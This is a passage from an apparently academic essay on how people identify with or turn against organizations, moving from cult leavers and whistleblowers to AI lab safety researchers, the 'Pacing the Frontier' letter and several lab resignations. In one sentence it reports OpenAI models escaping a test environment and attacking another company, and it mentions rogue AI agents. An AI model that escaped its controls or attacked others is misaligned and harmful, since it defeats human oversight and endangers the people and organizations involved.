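The low response rate makes these proportions uncertain. Introvigne directs CESNUR, a research centre that French opponents of cults accuse of defending cults, so hostile leavers may have thrown his questionnaire away. He suggests that hostile leavers' eagerness to argue with scholars might have offset this. Still, the bias would have to be very large for apostates to be the majority, and the survey gives good reason not to judge leavers by the ones who appear in public. Chryssides, in *The Insider/Outsider Debate*, makes a similar point about "career apostates", who write and give interviews about their experience and receive most of the media's attention.

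Besides providing an audience, an opposing group may influence how leavers see their past. Ten of Introvigne's respondents said that an anti-cult organization had played a part in their decision to leave. Nine of the ten called New Acropolis a dangerous cult, compared with 10.3% of the whole sample, and eight said it had used brainwashing, compared with 6.7%. Introvigne thinks that such organizations gave leavers a ready-made way to interpret their experience, but he acknowledges that people who already disliked New Acropolis may have been more likely to contact them. His survey cannot separate the two explanations. His accounts of it also differ on how many of the apostates had ever been in touch with an anti-cult organization. In 1999 he wrote that all of them had, while a later article in Bitter Winter gives 70%.

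Former members can also provide an audience for one another. Momen, himself a Baha'i, argues in *Marginality and apostasy in the Baha'i community* that former Baha'is used the Internet to form a community, which helped people on the margins of the religion become its opponents. Former members can become opponents long after they leave. *The War is Not Over* describes a woman who drifted away from Scientology as a teenager and later became one of its most vocal opponents in France, so how a researcher classified her would have depended on when the interview took place.

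### Can hostile leavers be trusted?

Scholars of religion have argued since the 1970s about whether to believe apostates. In *Apostates and New Religious Movements*, Wilson argues against believing them because an apostate has to justify both his earlier commitment and his sudden rejection of it, which gives him a motive to say that the group deceived him when he was vulnerable. Wilson notes that academics had come to recognize the resulting "atrocity story" as a genre. Sociologists such as Bromley and Anson Shupe studied how these stories affected the public and considered the truth of any given story irrelevant.

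They had some grounds for suspicion. In the 1970s, worried parents hired "deprogrammers" to remove their adult children from religious groups, sometimes by force, and argue them out of their beliefs. Kent and Swanson describe Linda Epstein, aged 19, whose father lured her to a hotel room in Toronto in 1975 so that deprogrammers could persuade her to leave the Hare Krishna movement. After three nights she signed a statement, written for her by the movement's opponents, saying that she would have killed her parents if its leaders had ordered it. By the end of the year she had rejoined, and she said she had signed under duress.

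Kent and Swanson believe that scholars went much too far when they generalized from such cases. Their main historical example is Ann-Eliza Young, who left both the Mormon church and her husband, its leader Brigham Young. Sociologists cited her 1875 memoir as a typical atrocity story, but modern historians have confirmed much of it, including her account of an emigration scheme in which Mormons hauled their belongings to Utah in handcarts. At least 220 of them died in 1856. Kent and Swanson also examined two court cases between former and current members, and concluded that most of the former members' information was credible, while current members often lied.

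Other sociologists had objected earlier. James Beckford thought it indefensible to rely only on ex-members, but equally indefensible to assume they had nothing interesting to tell. Robert Balch wondered whether reporters would ever have uncovered the Watergate scandal if they had treated the government the way his colleagues treated cults. Marybeth Ayella suggested that researchers consider how current associates affect the accounts of both former and current members.

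Kent is a party to this dispute, because other scholars criticized him for using ex-members' testimony in his research on Scientology. Two court cases are also too few to show that leavers are generally more honest than members. But he and Swanson are right that a motive to exaggerate does not make a statement false, and that current members have motives too. Ayella's advice is the most sensible, and it implies treating different parts of a leaver's testimony differently. Researchers can check whether migrants died or whether a manager signed a document, but they can rarely check when a leaver first felt uneasy, which matters most for understanding her identity.

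### What whistleblowing does to a person

The political theorist C. Fred Alford listened to whistleblowers at a support group for over a year and interviewed others for *Whistleblowers: Broken Lives and Organizational Power* (2001). Many had lost their careers, and some had also lost their homes and marriages. Years later, they were still going over what had happened in exact chronological order, unable to end the story. Alford argued that, in practice, retaliation is what makes someone a whistleblower. On this view, a nurse who reports a dosing error has only done her job if her manager thanks her, but becomes a whistleblower if he fires her.

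Retaliation probably has this effect because it takes away other identities while making this one more important. The nurse loses her job, perhaps her profession, and the colleagues who knew her as a good nurse. Her lawyer needs dates and documents, so she spends her days reconstructing her last months at the hospital, and she may now think about the place more than she did when she worked there.

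For *Whistleblowing: Toward a New Theory* (2019), Kate Kenny interviewed people who had reported wrongdoing in finance. Some had worked in risk management or fraud investigation and regarded reporting problems as part of their job, as a safety researcher might. Kenny emphasizes that people need others to recognize them as the people they believe they are. Her interviewees saw themselves as conscientious professionals, but former employers and colleagues treated them as traitors or mentally unstable, and some could not find work in the industry again. A supportive journalist or campaign group can offer recognition, though it may recognize them only as whistleblowers.

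These findings suggest that an employee might report one bad practice because she cares about the company, as Packer's loyal dissenters do, and start to define herself against it only after it punishes her. But neither book can show how often this happens. People who report a problem, are thanked and forget about it do not join support groups, and researchers looking for whistleblowers are unlikely to find them.

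### How the story changes the past

The same mechanism appears in each of these literatures. Someone who leaves an organization needs an account of why she belonged and why she left. Other people help shape it by asking questions, doubting her or offering an explanation that has worked for them, and each retelling makes the account harder to abandon. Since the old organization is at the centre of the account, it remains part of how she describes herself. This can happen whether she remembers the organization fondly, as many Penn State alumni did, or has come to hate it.

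The mechanism also undermines most of the evidence for it. If people revise their accounts after leaving, the doubts they describe to an interviewer may be partly a product of the exit. A small worry that a researcher would have forgotten if she had stayed can become the first sign that something was wrong. Conversely, a contented former employee may forget how unhappy she was. Neither is necessarily lying. Introvigne writes that there is no "photographic" narrative of leaving.

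To illustrate why this matters, the table gives disidentification scores, from 1 to 5, for three imaginary safety researchers who each publicly criticize their former company.

| | Actual score before leaving | Score a year after leaving | Earlier score as she remembers it a year after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was already an opponent | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| She became one later and knows it | 2 | 4 | 2 |
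| She became one later and misremembers | 2 | 4 | 4 |

An interviewer who meets the researchers a year after they leave has only the information in the last two columns, which are identical for the first and third researchers. But the first left because she opposed the company, while the third came to oppose it after leaving. The study of Penn State has the same problem, because most of its messages came from people who wrote once, after the scandal, and described their earlier pride from memory.

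To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to run a before-and-after study like the one at Princeton and keep questioning employees for several years after they left the company. They would ask them to recall their earlier answers, to measure how much their memories had changed. They would also need the dates of any retaliation and of each person's first contact with journalists, lawyers and campaigners. If disidentification rose only after that contact, socialization by the company's opponents would be a more likely explanation than if it had been high all along. Colleagues who had similar doubts but stayed, or left without complaint, would provide the comparison that Ebaugh's interviews lack.

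If hostile leavers were as common as in the New Acropolis survey, researchers would have to follow about 430 leavers to find 50 hostile ones, and many more employees to find those 430 leavers. They would also need to keep employees' answers from the employer. A company could use a dated record of an employee's doubts to dismiss or discredit her later, and employees who suspected that the company could read the record would not answer honestly.

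## What serving lab staff say

Posts and essays by current AI lab staff record what they were willing to say at the time, whereas former employees describe their old doubts from memory, and their accounts may have changed since they left. But employers can also read what current staff publish. Even so, safety researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written publicly that their industry's work could end in catastrophe, and some have explained why they continue to do it.

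### Agreeing with a colleague who resigned

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of his warning and stayed at the company.

One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one. In a second post, quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could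 Kill Us All'* (2026), he said he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until one is superintelligent.

The other was Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic. He opened his thread by saying he was writing "in a personal capacity". He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He said the developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible developers. According to Marks, researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align them. "Insofar as there is a plan", he wrote, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment research to align their successors better than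 people can align today's models.

Both men confirmed Coxon's account of what people at the labs believe. Neither repeated his accusation that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and Hubinger came close to rejecting it when he said the company was trying its best. A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, went further, calling Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

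A researcher can believe that AI is dangerous without distrusting the people who build it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about humans losing control of advanced AI. The respondents worked in many places and were not judging any company's managers. Hubinger's estimate is startling, but it would not distinguish him from many researchers who have no grievance against an employer.

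Neither man wrote that Anthropic's leaders had lied or would break a promise. Hubinger worries that people who are doing their best may fail. Marks comes closer to distrust when he lists commercial incentives among the reasons for continuing, since they could lead a well-meaning executive astray. But he was describing the whole industry, and he did not say how far he thought his own leaders had given in to those incentives.

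Their pronouns are a small clue about identification. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone and that "we do not yet have a plan". The missing plan is Anthropic's, and he includes himself among the people who lack it. Marks wrote about "AI developers" and "their technology", as an outsider might, and used "we" only for the people trying to control AI systems. He may identify less with the company than Hubinger does, but the difference could equally be stylistic, because he had promised readers a bird's-eye view and had just said that he was not speaking for Anthropic.

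Judging only by a few short posts, Hubinger resembles Ana, the hypothetical loyal dissenter, more than Ruth, who defines herself partly against her company. The posts show no sign that he regards Anthropic as an opponent.

### Joining despite the danger

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, before leaving for Anthropic, where he now works on Claude's values. He published an essay about the move in November 2025. He thought the job might be the best way for him to help the world through the arrival of advanced AI, but he was not sure.

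Carlsmith's essay is harsher on the AI industry than Hubinger's or Marks's posts. He estimated a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's whole future. He wrote that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who chose to work there should face this. He thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and argued that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would let any existing company build superintelligence with what it currently knows.

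He then went through the main objections to taking the job.

| Objection | Carlsmith's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic does more harm than good | He thinks it probably does more good, but would consider working there even if it did not, as long as his own work helped |
| People should try to restrain AI development, and can do that better from outside | Restraint mainly buys time for safety research, which somebody has to do, and a lab can support restraint by sharing evidence of danger |
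| Anthropic already employs too much of the safety community's talent | He accepts that he is making this worse |
| Employees cannot speak freely | He agreed terms for public writing in advance, and would treat their failure as a strong reason to leave |
| Colleagues and money will change his views | He published his main views before joining and plans to stay in touch with people who disagree |
| Joining looks like an endorsement | He wrote the essay partly to show how limited his endorsement was |

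Carlsmith relies mainly on the first answer. He argues that a leading AI company can do useful things that outsiders cannot, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models and sharing the results, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He weighs this against Anthropic's contribution to the race between companies. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he concedes that the comparison is hard to make, because one also has to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

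Because Carlsmith separates the value of Anthropic from the value of his own job there, he also doesn't have to identify with the company to work for it. He could decide that Anthropic was bad for the world and still have a reason to stay, whereas someone who joined because she believed in the company would have a problem when it disappointed her.

The essay does express a mild distrust of leadership. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite the commercial pressure to continue. He expects well-intentioned leaders to be strongly tempted, rather than to act in bad faith.

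He writes that he is "proud to have been a part of" Open Philanthropy and will carry it with him, which is close to what the Penn State researchers called legacy identification. He says nothing so personal about Anthropic, whose merits he assesses almost as an outside analyst would, unsurprisingly, since he hadn't started work there yet. The essay therefore shows how somebody can join a lab with strong loyalty to a cause, some distrust, and little or no identification with the company, but it was written too early to show how months of working there affected his loyalties.

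Carlsmith describes mixed feelings. Part of him was excited about the new job, and another part felt heavier because "this is not something that we are ready to do". Here "we" means humanity and "this" means designing the character of powerful AI systems. His ambivalence is about the task, so it would not count as ambivalent identification with Anthropic. He would presumably feel the same if a government or a university were doing the work.

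### How researchers live with the conflict

Loyalty to a mission is the most common justification in these texts. Marks ended his thread by explaining that he works at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind wrote, "I dedicated my career to AGI safety and alignment" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, an article in the newsletter thezvi about a joint letter of July 2026, includes his remark and several others by lab staff. In both cases the employer is a means to an end. A researcher who sees her employer this way can criticize it without feeling that she is attacking herself, and she can leave for a better place to do the same work. In the terms used earlier, she is committed to the company for as long as it is useful, but she need not identify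 with it. Loyalty to a particular team is harder to find in these texts, perhaps because researchers express it to the team rather than to strangers.

This only partly resembles the split identification of the Catholic reformers. Marks and Dotiwalla describe an ideal they serve, but do not describe themselves as opponents of anyone at their companies.

Researchers also compare their employer with less careful rivals. Carlsmith wrote that he felt more comfortable going to Anthropic than to some of its competitors, because he thought better of its attitude to safety. In an online discussion, Hubinger described Anthropic as "very good", but warned readers to take into account that he worked there. Social identity theory would predict such comparisons, since people like to think well of their groups relative to others. The comparisons may also be correct, but they set a low standard. If everyone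 agrees which of five companies is the most reckless, employees of the other four can all say that their firm is more responsible than that one, however dangerous all five are. A researcher who judges her company this way may never find a reason to leave, because it can become less careful every year and still be more careful than one of its rivals.

Conditions for leaving are a partial remedy. Carlsmith named several: losing the freedom to write what he wants, concluding that the move was a mistake, or finding more valuable work elsewhere, which he considered the most likely. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, gave a different kind of condition when Rob Wiblin asked him in an interview when an AI company should stop. Speaking for himself, he said he would not want to help develop a system that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were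 unclear, his decision would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments or other companies to act.

Some of these conditions are easier to apply than others. Carlsmith can tell whether Anthropic has blocked an essay, but it is much harder to tell whether the whole move was a mistake, because that depends on judgements his job may alter. Karnofsky's clear case may never occur in a clear form, and judging his unclear one requires political guesswork. Still, a condition that a researcher publishes before she needs it has some value as evidence. It gives later readers a dated record, which interviews with leavers lack, and makes it harder for her or them to misremember what she once considered unacceptable.

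All three Anthropic researchers say they are not speaking for the company. Marks said so at the top of his thread, while Hubinger and Carlsmith have standing notices on their forum profiles. Such notices leave employees free to disagree with their employer but don't show that they do, since employees of many organizations add them to avoid trouble with their press office. Hubinger said "we" about Anthropic even though his notice states that his posts do not represent its positions.

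Finally, researchers join colleagues at competing companies in requesting rules for all of them. An employee who publicly demands that her own company slow down is asking it to lose ground, and she may be the only person asking. A joint request lets her act on her worry without asking her employer to sacrifice anything alone. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who worried that safety work would fall behind the pace of development, asked of a coordinated slowdown, "why would we not at least try to have this option?"

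Ashforth, Rogers and colleagues distinguish four responses to ambivalence, including compromise and holism. Joint action looks most like compromise, while Carlsmith's essay is nearer to holism because it states both sides at full strength.

### Why signing "Pacing the Frontier" is not disidentification

The joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28, 2026, soon after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked another company. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,386 by the time Coxon resigned (Financial Express, 2026). People who read only the headlines could easily mistake it for a staff revolt.

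Its text is milder than that. The signers wrote that AI companies believe they could soon automate AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) calls the language careful and slightly vague.

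The letter blames the danger on competition and criticizes no employer. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Under Packer's model, a dissenter challenges a norm of her own group, but it is hard to identify a norm that a signer at either company was challenging.

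*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the launch-day list of signatories, which includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, along with Hubinger, Carlsmith and Coxon. Coxon resigned six weeks after signing and denounced the company, so a signature alone doesn't show how the signer feels about Anthropic.

Signing rates show the same pattern. The figures below are rough because they use LinkedIn to estimate the number of employees. They come from a count by Andrew Trask on the evening of the launch, quoted by thezvi.

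| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Estimated staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's and five times the rate of Google DeepMind's. People may sign more readily when their chief executive and several co-founders have signed, and Anthropic may attract people who already worry about AI. This explanation is more likely than greater hostility to their employer.

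Some signers may nevertheless have disidentified with their company. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 employees disidentify, and that 16% of them sign, compared with 8% of their colleagues. Eight of the 50 would sign, along with 76 of the other 950, so fewer than one signer in ten would be disidentified. This result does not depend much on the exact numbers unless disidentification is common.

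The 267 anonymous signatures, nearly a quarter of the launch-day total, are more intriguing, because someone who agrees with her chief executive should not need to hide it from him. But a signer's anonymity can't be used as evidence of distrust unless we know whom she was hiding from. She may have feared her manager, signed before she knew that the company approved, or been thinking of hostile strangers or a future employer.

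Staff signed for very different reasons, too. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that survival required a coordinated slowdown. His colleague Vie McCoy, who looks forward to a galaxy shared with artificial superintelligences, wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight a permanent pause. Another OpenAI researcher, Geoff Penington, said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder. That is an unusual wish for an employee to have about his own work, and it comes closer to ambivalence than anything in the letter, though like Carlsmith's unease it is about the work and not OpenAI.

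A stronger statement would better distinguish people's views. The Center for AI Safety describes an earlier open letter, with over 50,000 signatories, that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A lab researcher who signed it would be asking governments to forbid what her employer is trying to build. Not signing would still prove little. Carlsmith favours some form of global prohibition but had not signed because he wanted to think more about what kind of public support such a rule should require.

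### Do staff and leaders simply agree?

The endorsements raise the possibility that there is no split to explain, because safety researchers and their leaders may have the same fears. Hubinger may only have been saying bluntly what his managers say more politely. Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority fits this reading, as does a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shortly before Coxon resigned. According to Financial Express, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer, a statement that might seem disloyal from a junior researcher at OpenAI.

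Interviews offer some support. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. The rest came from universities, other companies and nonprofits. The team found participants through published papers, conference workshops, personal contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed a prepared list of topics, with room for others. Field then grouped the answers into themes, using Claude to help sort people's positions on a few questions.

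All the participants at frontier companies said colleagues regularly discussed AI systems improving themselves. Participant 6 said, "I've been impressed so far, at least internally ...", and added that leaders raised worries about this themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Participant 7 said such discussions were "encouraged by the top", and contrasted this with universities, where people feared losing funding if they brought the subject up.

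This is direct evidence from inside the labs, and it counts against the idea that their leaders suppress talk of danger. But the study was about automating AI research, not trust in management. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% took part. Their list describes every participant at a frontier company as a research scientist, so it doesn't show who works on safety. Participants knew they could review their quotations before publication, which may have helped some speak freely and allowed others to remove candid remarks. The interviews also took place about a year before the events of summer 2026, so Participant 6's "so far" may no longer hold.

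Participant 6 praised leaders for talking about the risk, which is only part of what trust requires. A researcher might be sure that her chief executive worries about extinction and equally sure that he will release the next model on schedule, so she would agree with him about the danger but distrust his decision. A staff survey would therefore need separate questions about whether leaders discuss this risk openly and whether employees expect them to give up something valuable because of it.

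Agreement about danger can even make distrust worse. A worried researcher can attribute a chief executive's decisions to ignorance if he sincerely thinks his product is harmless, but not if he has publicly agreed with her about the danger and goes ahead anyway. She might then conclude that he cares more about winning, or that he believes a less careful company would otherwise win, which is the explanation Marks gives. Her view of the company probably depends more on which explanation she accepts than on how likely she thinks extinction is.

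People at the labs do not all agree. Carlsmith described himself as substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, including its leaders, and thought he might push harder than the company for regulation. Still, these public signers and writers are better described as people with a common aim who partly disagree than as two hostile camps.

### Money and influence

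A cynic would say that researchers stay because the labs pay them extremely well. Nolan reports that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing its own listing. Employees who own shares have a financial reason not to resign just before a listing, and not to push for decisions that would lower the share price.

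When readers challenged Carlsmith about accepting shares, he agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that a decision in favour of safety could cost employees a lot of money. But he also valued what the money could make possible, including donations, security for his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He planned to accept the shares for now, keep his finances healthy enough to leave, and reconsider as he learned more about the job.

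Another Anthropic employee, replying in the same discussion, thought the shares hardly affected his or her judgement. The employee considered a more likely influence to be a stable, high-status job, a social circle at work, reluctance to hurt people's feelings or the attraction of being in the know. A critic answered that people are often unaware of what influences them, which is true of the critic as well. Several items on the employee's list are also ordinary sources of identification. Someone who stays because her friends are there and the work makes her feel important may be staying for her identity, regardless of what she would say about money.

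Pay can keep employees at a company whether they support it, oppose it or don't care about it. Staying through a scandal therefore doesn't show that a researcher still identifies with the company, since she might lose a lot of money by leaving.

Wanting influence is similarly hard to interpret. Carlsmith wanted to help design Claude's character and to learn how decisions at a frontier lab are really made, and he could do neither as well from outside. Someone who disidentified with the company could give the same reasons. If money keeps such a person at the company, she should become more likely to leave once she has sold her shares. If influence keeps her there, she should leave when managers stop using her work, even if the shares are still rising. Records of departures before and after a stock market listing might help separate the two explanations, provided they include people who left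 quietly.

### Writing with the employer as a reader

Some critics think the warnings are salesmanship. Axios reports that they accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating their products' power to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals. The Axios journalists were unconvinced, because they had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. David Krueger, who co-wrote the interview study, has also rejected the idea that talk of extinction is a publicity stunt. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, he pointed out that the concerns are decades older than either company, though he allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. This history shows that the companies did not invent the concerns, but it does not explain why any particular employee is repeating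 them now.

Employers can also shape what staff write without telling them to lie. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed to get its approval for any public writing about his work there. He may write freely about other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks for himself, and he keeps the communications team informally updated. He showed the team the essay, which contains his harshest public judgements of Anthropic, before he published it. These terms are generous by the standards of most companies, and the essay is evidence that they leave room for severe criticism. He acknowledged that social pressure could affect him in ways that the written rules do not.

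Collective statements have to satisfy an even wider audience. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, called "Pacing the Frontier" "softpedaling". He suspected that one phrase about "emerging risks" was meant to suggest hacking incidents to the public and human extinction to the signers. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. The wording shows how much the signers were willing to say together, though some of them clearly believed a good deal more.

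An Anthropic employee's public opinion of the company could be more or less favorable than her private one. According to The National, the company has made responsible AI development a core part of its identity, and Amodei has called for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems. An employee who publicly warns that AI might kill everyone may therefore be acting as a loyal member, though the same warning would be dissent at a firm whose leaders dismissed the danger. Packer's model requires knowing a group's norms before classifying anything a member says, and outsiders know the norms of AI labs mostly from what their staff choose to publish.

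A lab employee would reveal more by naming a decision her own leaders made, explaining why it was wrong and saying what she would do if they repeated it. Hubinger and Marks wrote about a subject as difficult as extinction, but neither named a decision by an Anthropic executive when replying to Coxon.

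## Former lab staff as public critics

Former employees can accuse a company's leaders more freely than current ones can, and some AI lab staff did so as they resigned. Their letters and posts are the best public evidence on whether anyone has come to disidentify with an AI lab.

### Five departures

In spring 2024, two researchers left OpenAI and publicly explained why. Jan Leike, who led its alignment research, wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022, wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of how AI might develop.

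Two more researchers resigned within days of each other in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, posted his letter to colleagues, in which he warned that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in a New York Times essay. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), she had "deep reservations" about the company's advertising strategy and worried that ChatGPT could manipulate its users.

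Coxon, who resigned on September 8, 2026, is now the best known of the five, but he worked on pretraining rather than safety. In pretraining, a model is trained on huge amounts of text, images and code. Will DePue, a former colleague, says in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* that "Jacob is building the brain" while somebody else teaches it how to behave. Coxon's case shows how a lab employee can turn against the industry, but it is only indirect evidence about safety staff.

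| Person | Work | Main objection | Kind of departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Alignment at OpenAI | Leaders put products ahead of safety | Left for a rival lab |
| Kokotajlo | Governance at OpenAI | The company would not act responsibly when it mattered most | Took up criticism as a vocation |
| Sharma | Safeguards at Anthropic | People find it hard to act on their values | Left to write and study poetry |
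| Hitzig | Research at OpenAI | Advertising and possible manipulation of users | Criticized a policy |
| Coxon | Pretraining at Anthropic | Companies are racing towards superintelligence | Left the industry, then campaigned for a slowdown |

Leike rejected OpenAI but went on to do similar work at Anthropic, so he can hardly have turned against frontier labs in general. Anthropic's founders had also quit OpenAI, and started the company in 2021, according to ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). A critic of one policy, such as advertising, might be content if the company dropped it. Someone who leaves the industry has made a bigger break, but may have done so only because they wanted a different life.

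Kokotajlo's route is the most likely to keep a former employer at the centre of a person's identity, because the person's authority as a critic comes partly from having worked there. But Bromley's account of apostates implies that a person can occupy the role of opponent without feeling like one.

### What leavers could lose

Until May 2024, criticizing OpenAI after leaving could be very expensive. Vox reported that month that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage it, which also forbade them to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

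After the report, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company told former employees they would keep their equity and released most of them from the promise.

These terms make friendly farewells from that period hard to interpret. When Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AGI. He may have meant it, but readers could not assume that any departing employee was free to write the opposite, and the silence of others is even less informative.

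Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes him as giving up his shares, but he had not yet earned them, whereas Kokotajlo risked a stake he already had. Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, which he accused of the same recklessness.

Both men made a real sacrifice, which is good evidence that they were sincere. It is weaker evidence about their identities, because a researcher who merely distrusted her company might also give up a great deal to be free to warn people about it.

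Whistleblower law offers limited help with complaints like these. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids AI developers to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law to the authorities or to managers. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Many safety researchers would probably qualify, but a pretraining researcher probably would not. Posting on X also does not count as reporting to the authorities.

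New York City may add its own protections. One bill before the City Council would give whistleblowers part of any fines or penalties that follow from their reports, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The bill would help an employee who had evidence of a violation, but not one who thought her employer's lawful plans were intolerably dangerous. It would also give future accusers a financial motive, which Coxon and Kokotajlo lacked.

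Current employees who share information still risk their jobs. Dugan writes in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue AI agents. Morgan Dwyer, the company's head of policy development and operations, told the City Council that she had no part in the decision and did not know whether the researchers were fired for that reason. She said OpenAI had strong internal policies against retaliation for reporting safety concerns.

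### Reading the resignation texts

Elsbach and Bhattacharya's definition of disidentification suggests three questions to ask about any resignation text:

1. Does the author separate who she is from what the company is? Resigning ends her membership, but she may still identify with the company.
2. Does she put the company in a hostile category, such as rival or enemy? Calling it careless or mistaken is not enough.
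3. Does she make her opposition to the company part of who she is?

A text is clear evidence of disidentification only if the answer to all three questions is yes. Signs of identification, such as pride or the word "we", need separate attention because an ambivalent author would show both identification and disidentification.

The table applies the first two questions to Leike's posts, Sharma's letter and Coxon's thread. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* and Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* quote much of Sharma's letter, and Financial Express and Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* quote long passages of the thread. The table omits the third question because the answer is no for every line.

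| Author | Line | Separates himself? | Hostile category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | "I love my team" | No | No |
| Leike | Safety should get much more of "our bandwidth" | No, he still says "our" | No |
| Leike | Safety has "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Partly | No, he objects to priorities |
| Leike | He is counting on OpenAI's remaining staff to change its culture | Partly | No, he treats them as allies |
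| Sharma | His successes include defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism | No, he takes pride in them | No |
| Sharma | It is hard to "let our values govern our actions" | No, he includes himself | No |
| Sharma | People "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" | Partly | No |
| Sharma | The world faces "a whole series of interconnected crises" | No | No, AI is only one of them |
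| Coxon | "I spent the last three years doing pretraining research" | No, he did the work he condemns | No |
| Coxon | "Neither company is acting responsibly" | Yes | No, he judges their conduct |
| Coxon | They are "gambling with our lives" | Yes | Partly, since they threaten him too |
| Coxon | Anthropic's staff are "locked in a race to get there first" | Yes | No, they are trapped |
| Coxon | Accepting the race is "a hubristic gamble" | Yes | Partly |
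| Coxon | "If you are a lab researcher, I urge you" to think about the next few years | Yes | No, he hopes to persuade them |

Leike wrote like a loyal dissenter who had run out of patience. A day after leaving, he was still worried that "we aren't on a trajectory to get there", and he wanted OpenAI to become a company that put safety first. His attachment resembles the legacy identification of the Penn State alumni, though he had only just left. He next worked for OpenAI's most direct competitor, but in the posts he never treats OpenAI as a rival.

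Sharma's letter is so gentle that it hardly criticizes Anthropic. His complaint that people struggle to act on their values could apply to a hospital or a city government. But he first wrote the letter for colleagues, and most people would soften their criticism for that audience.

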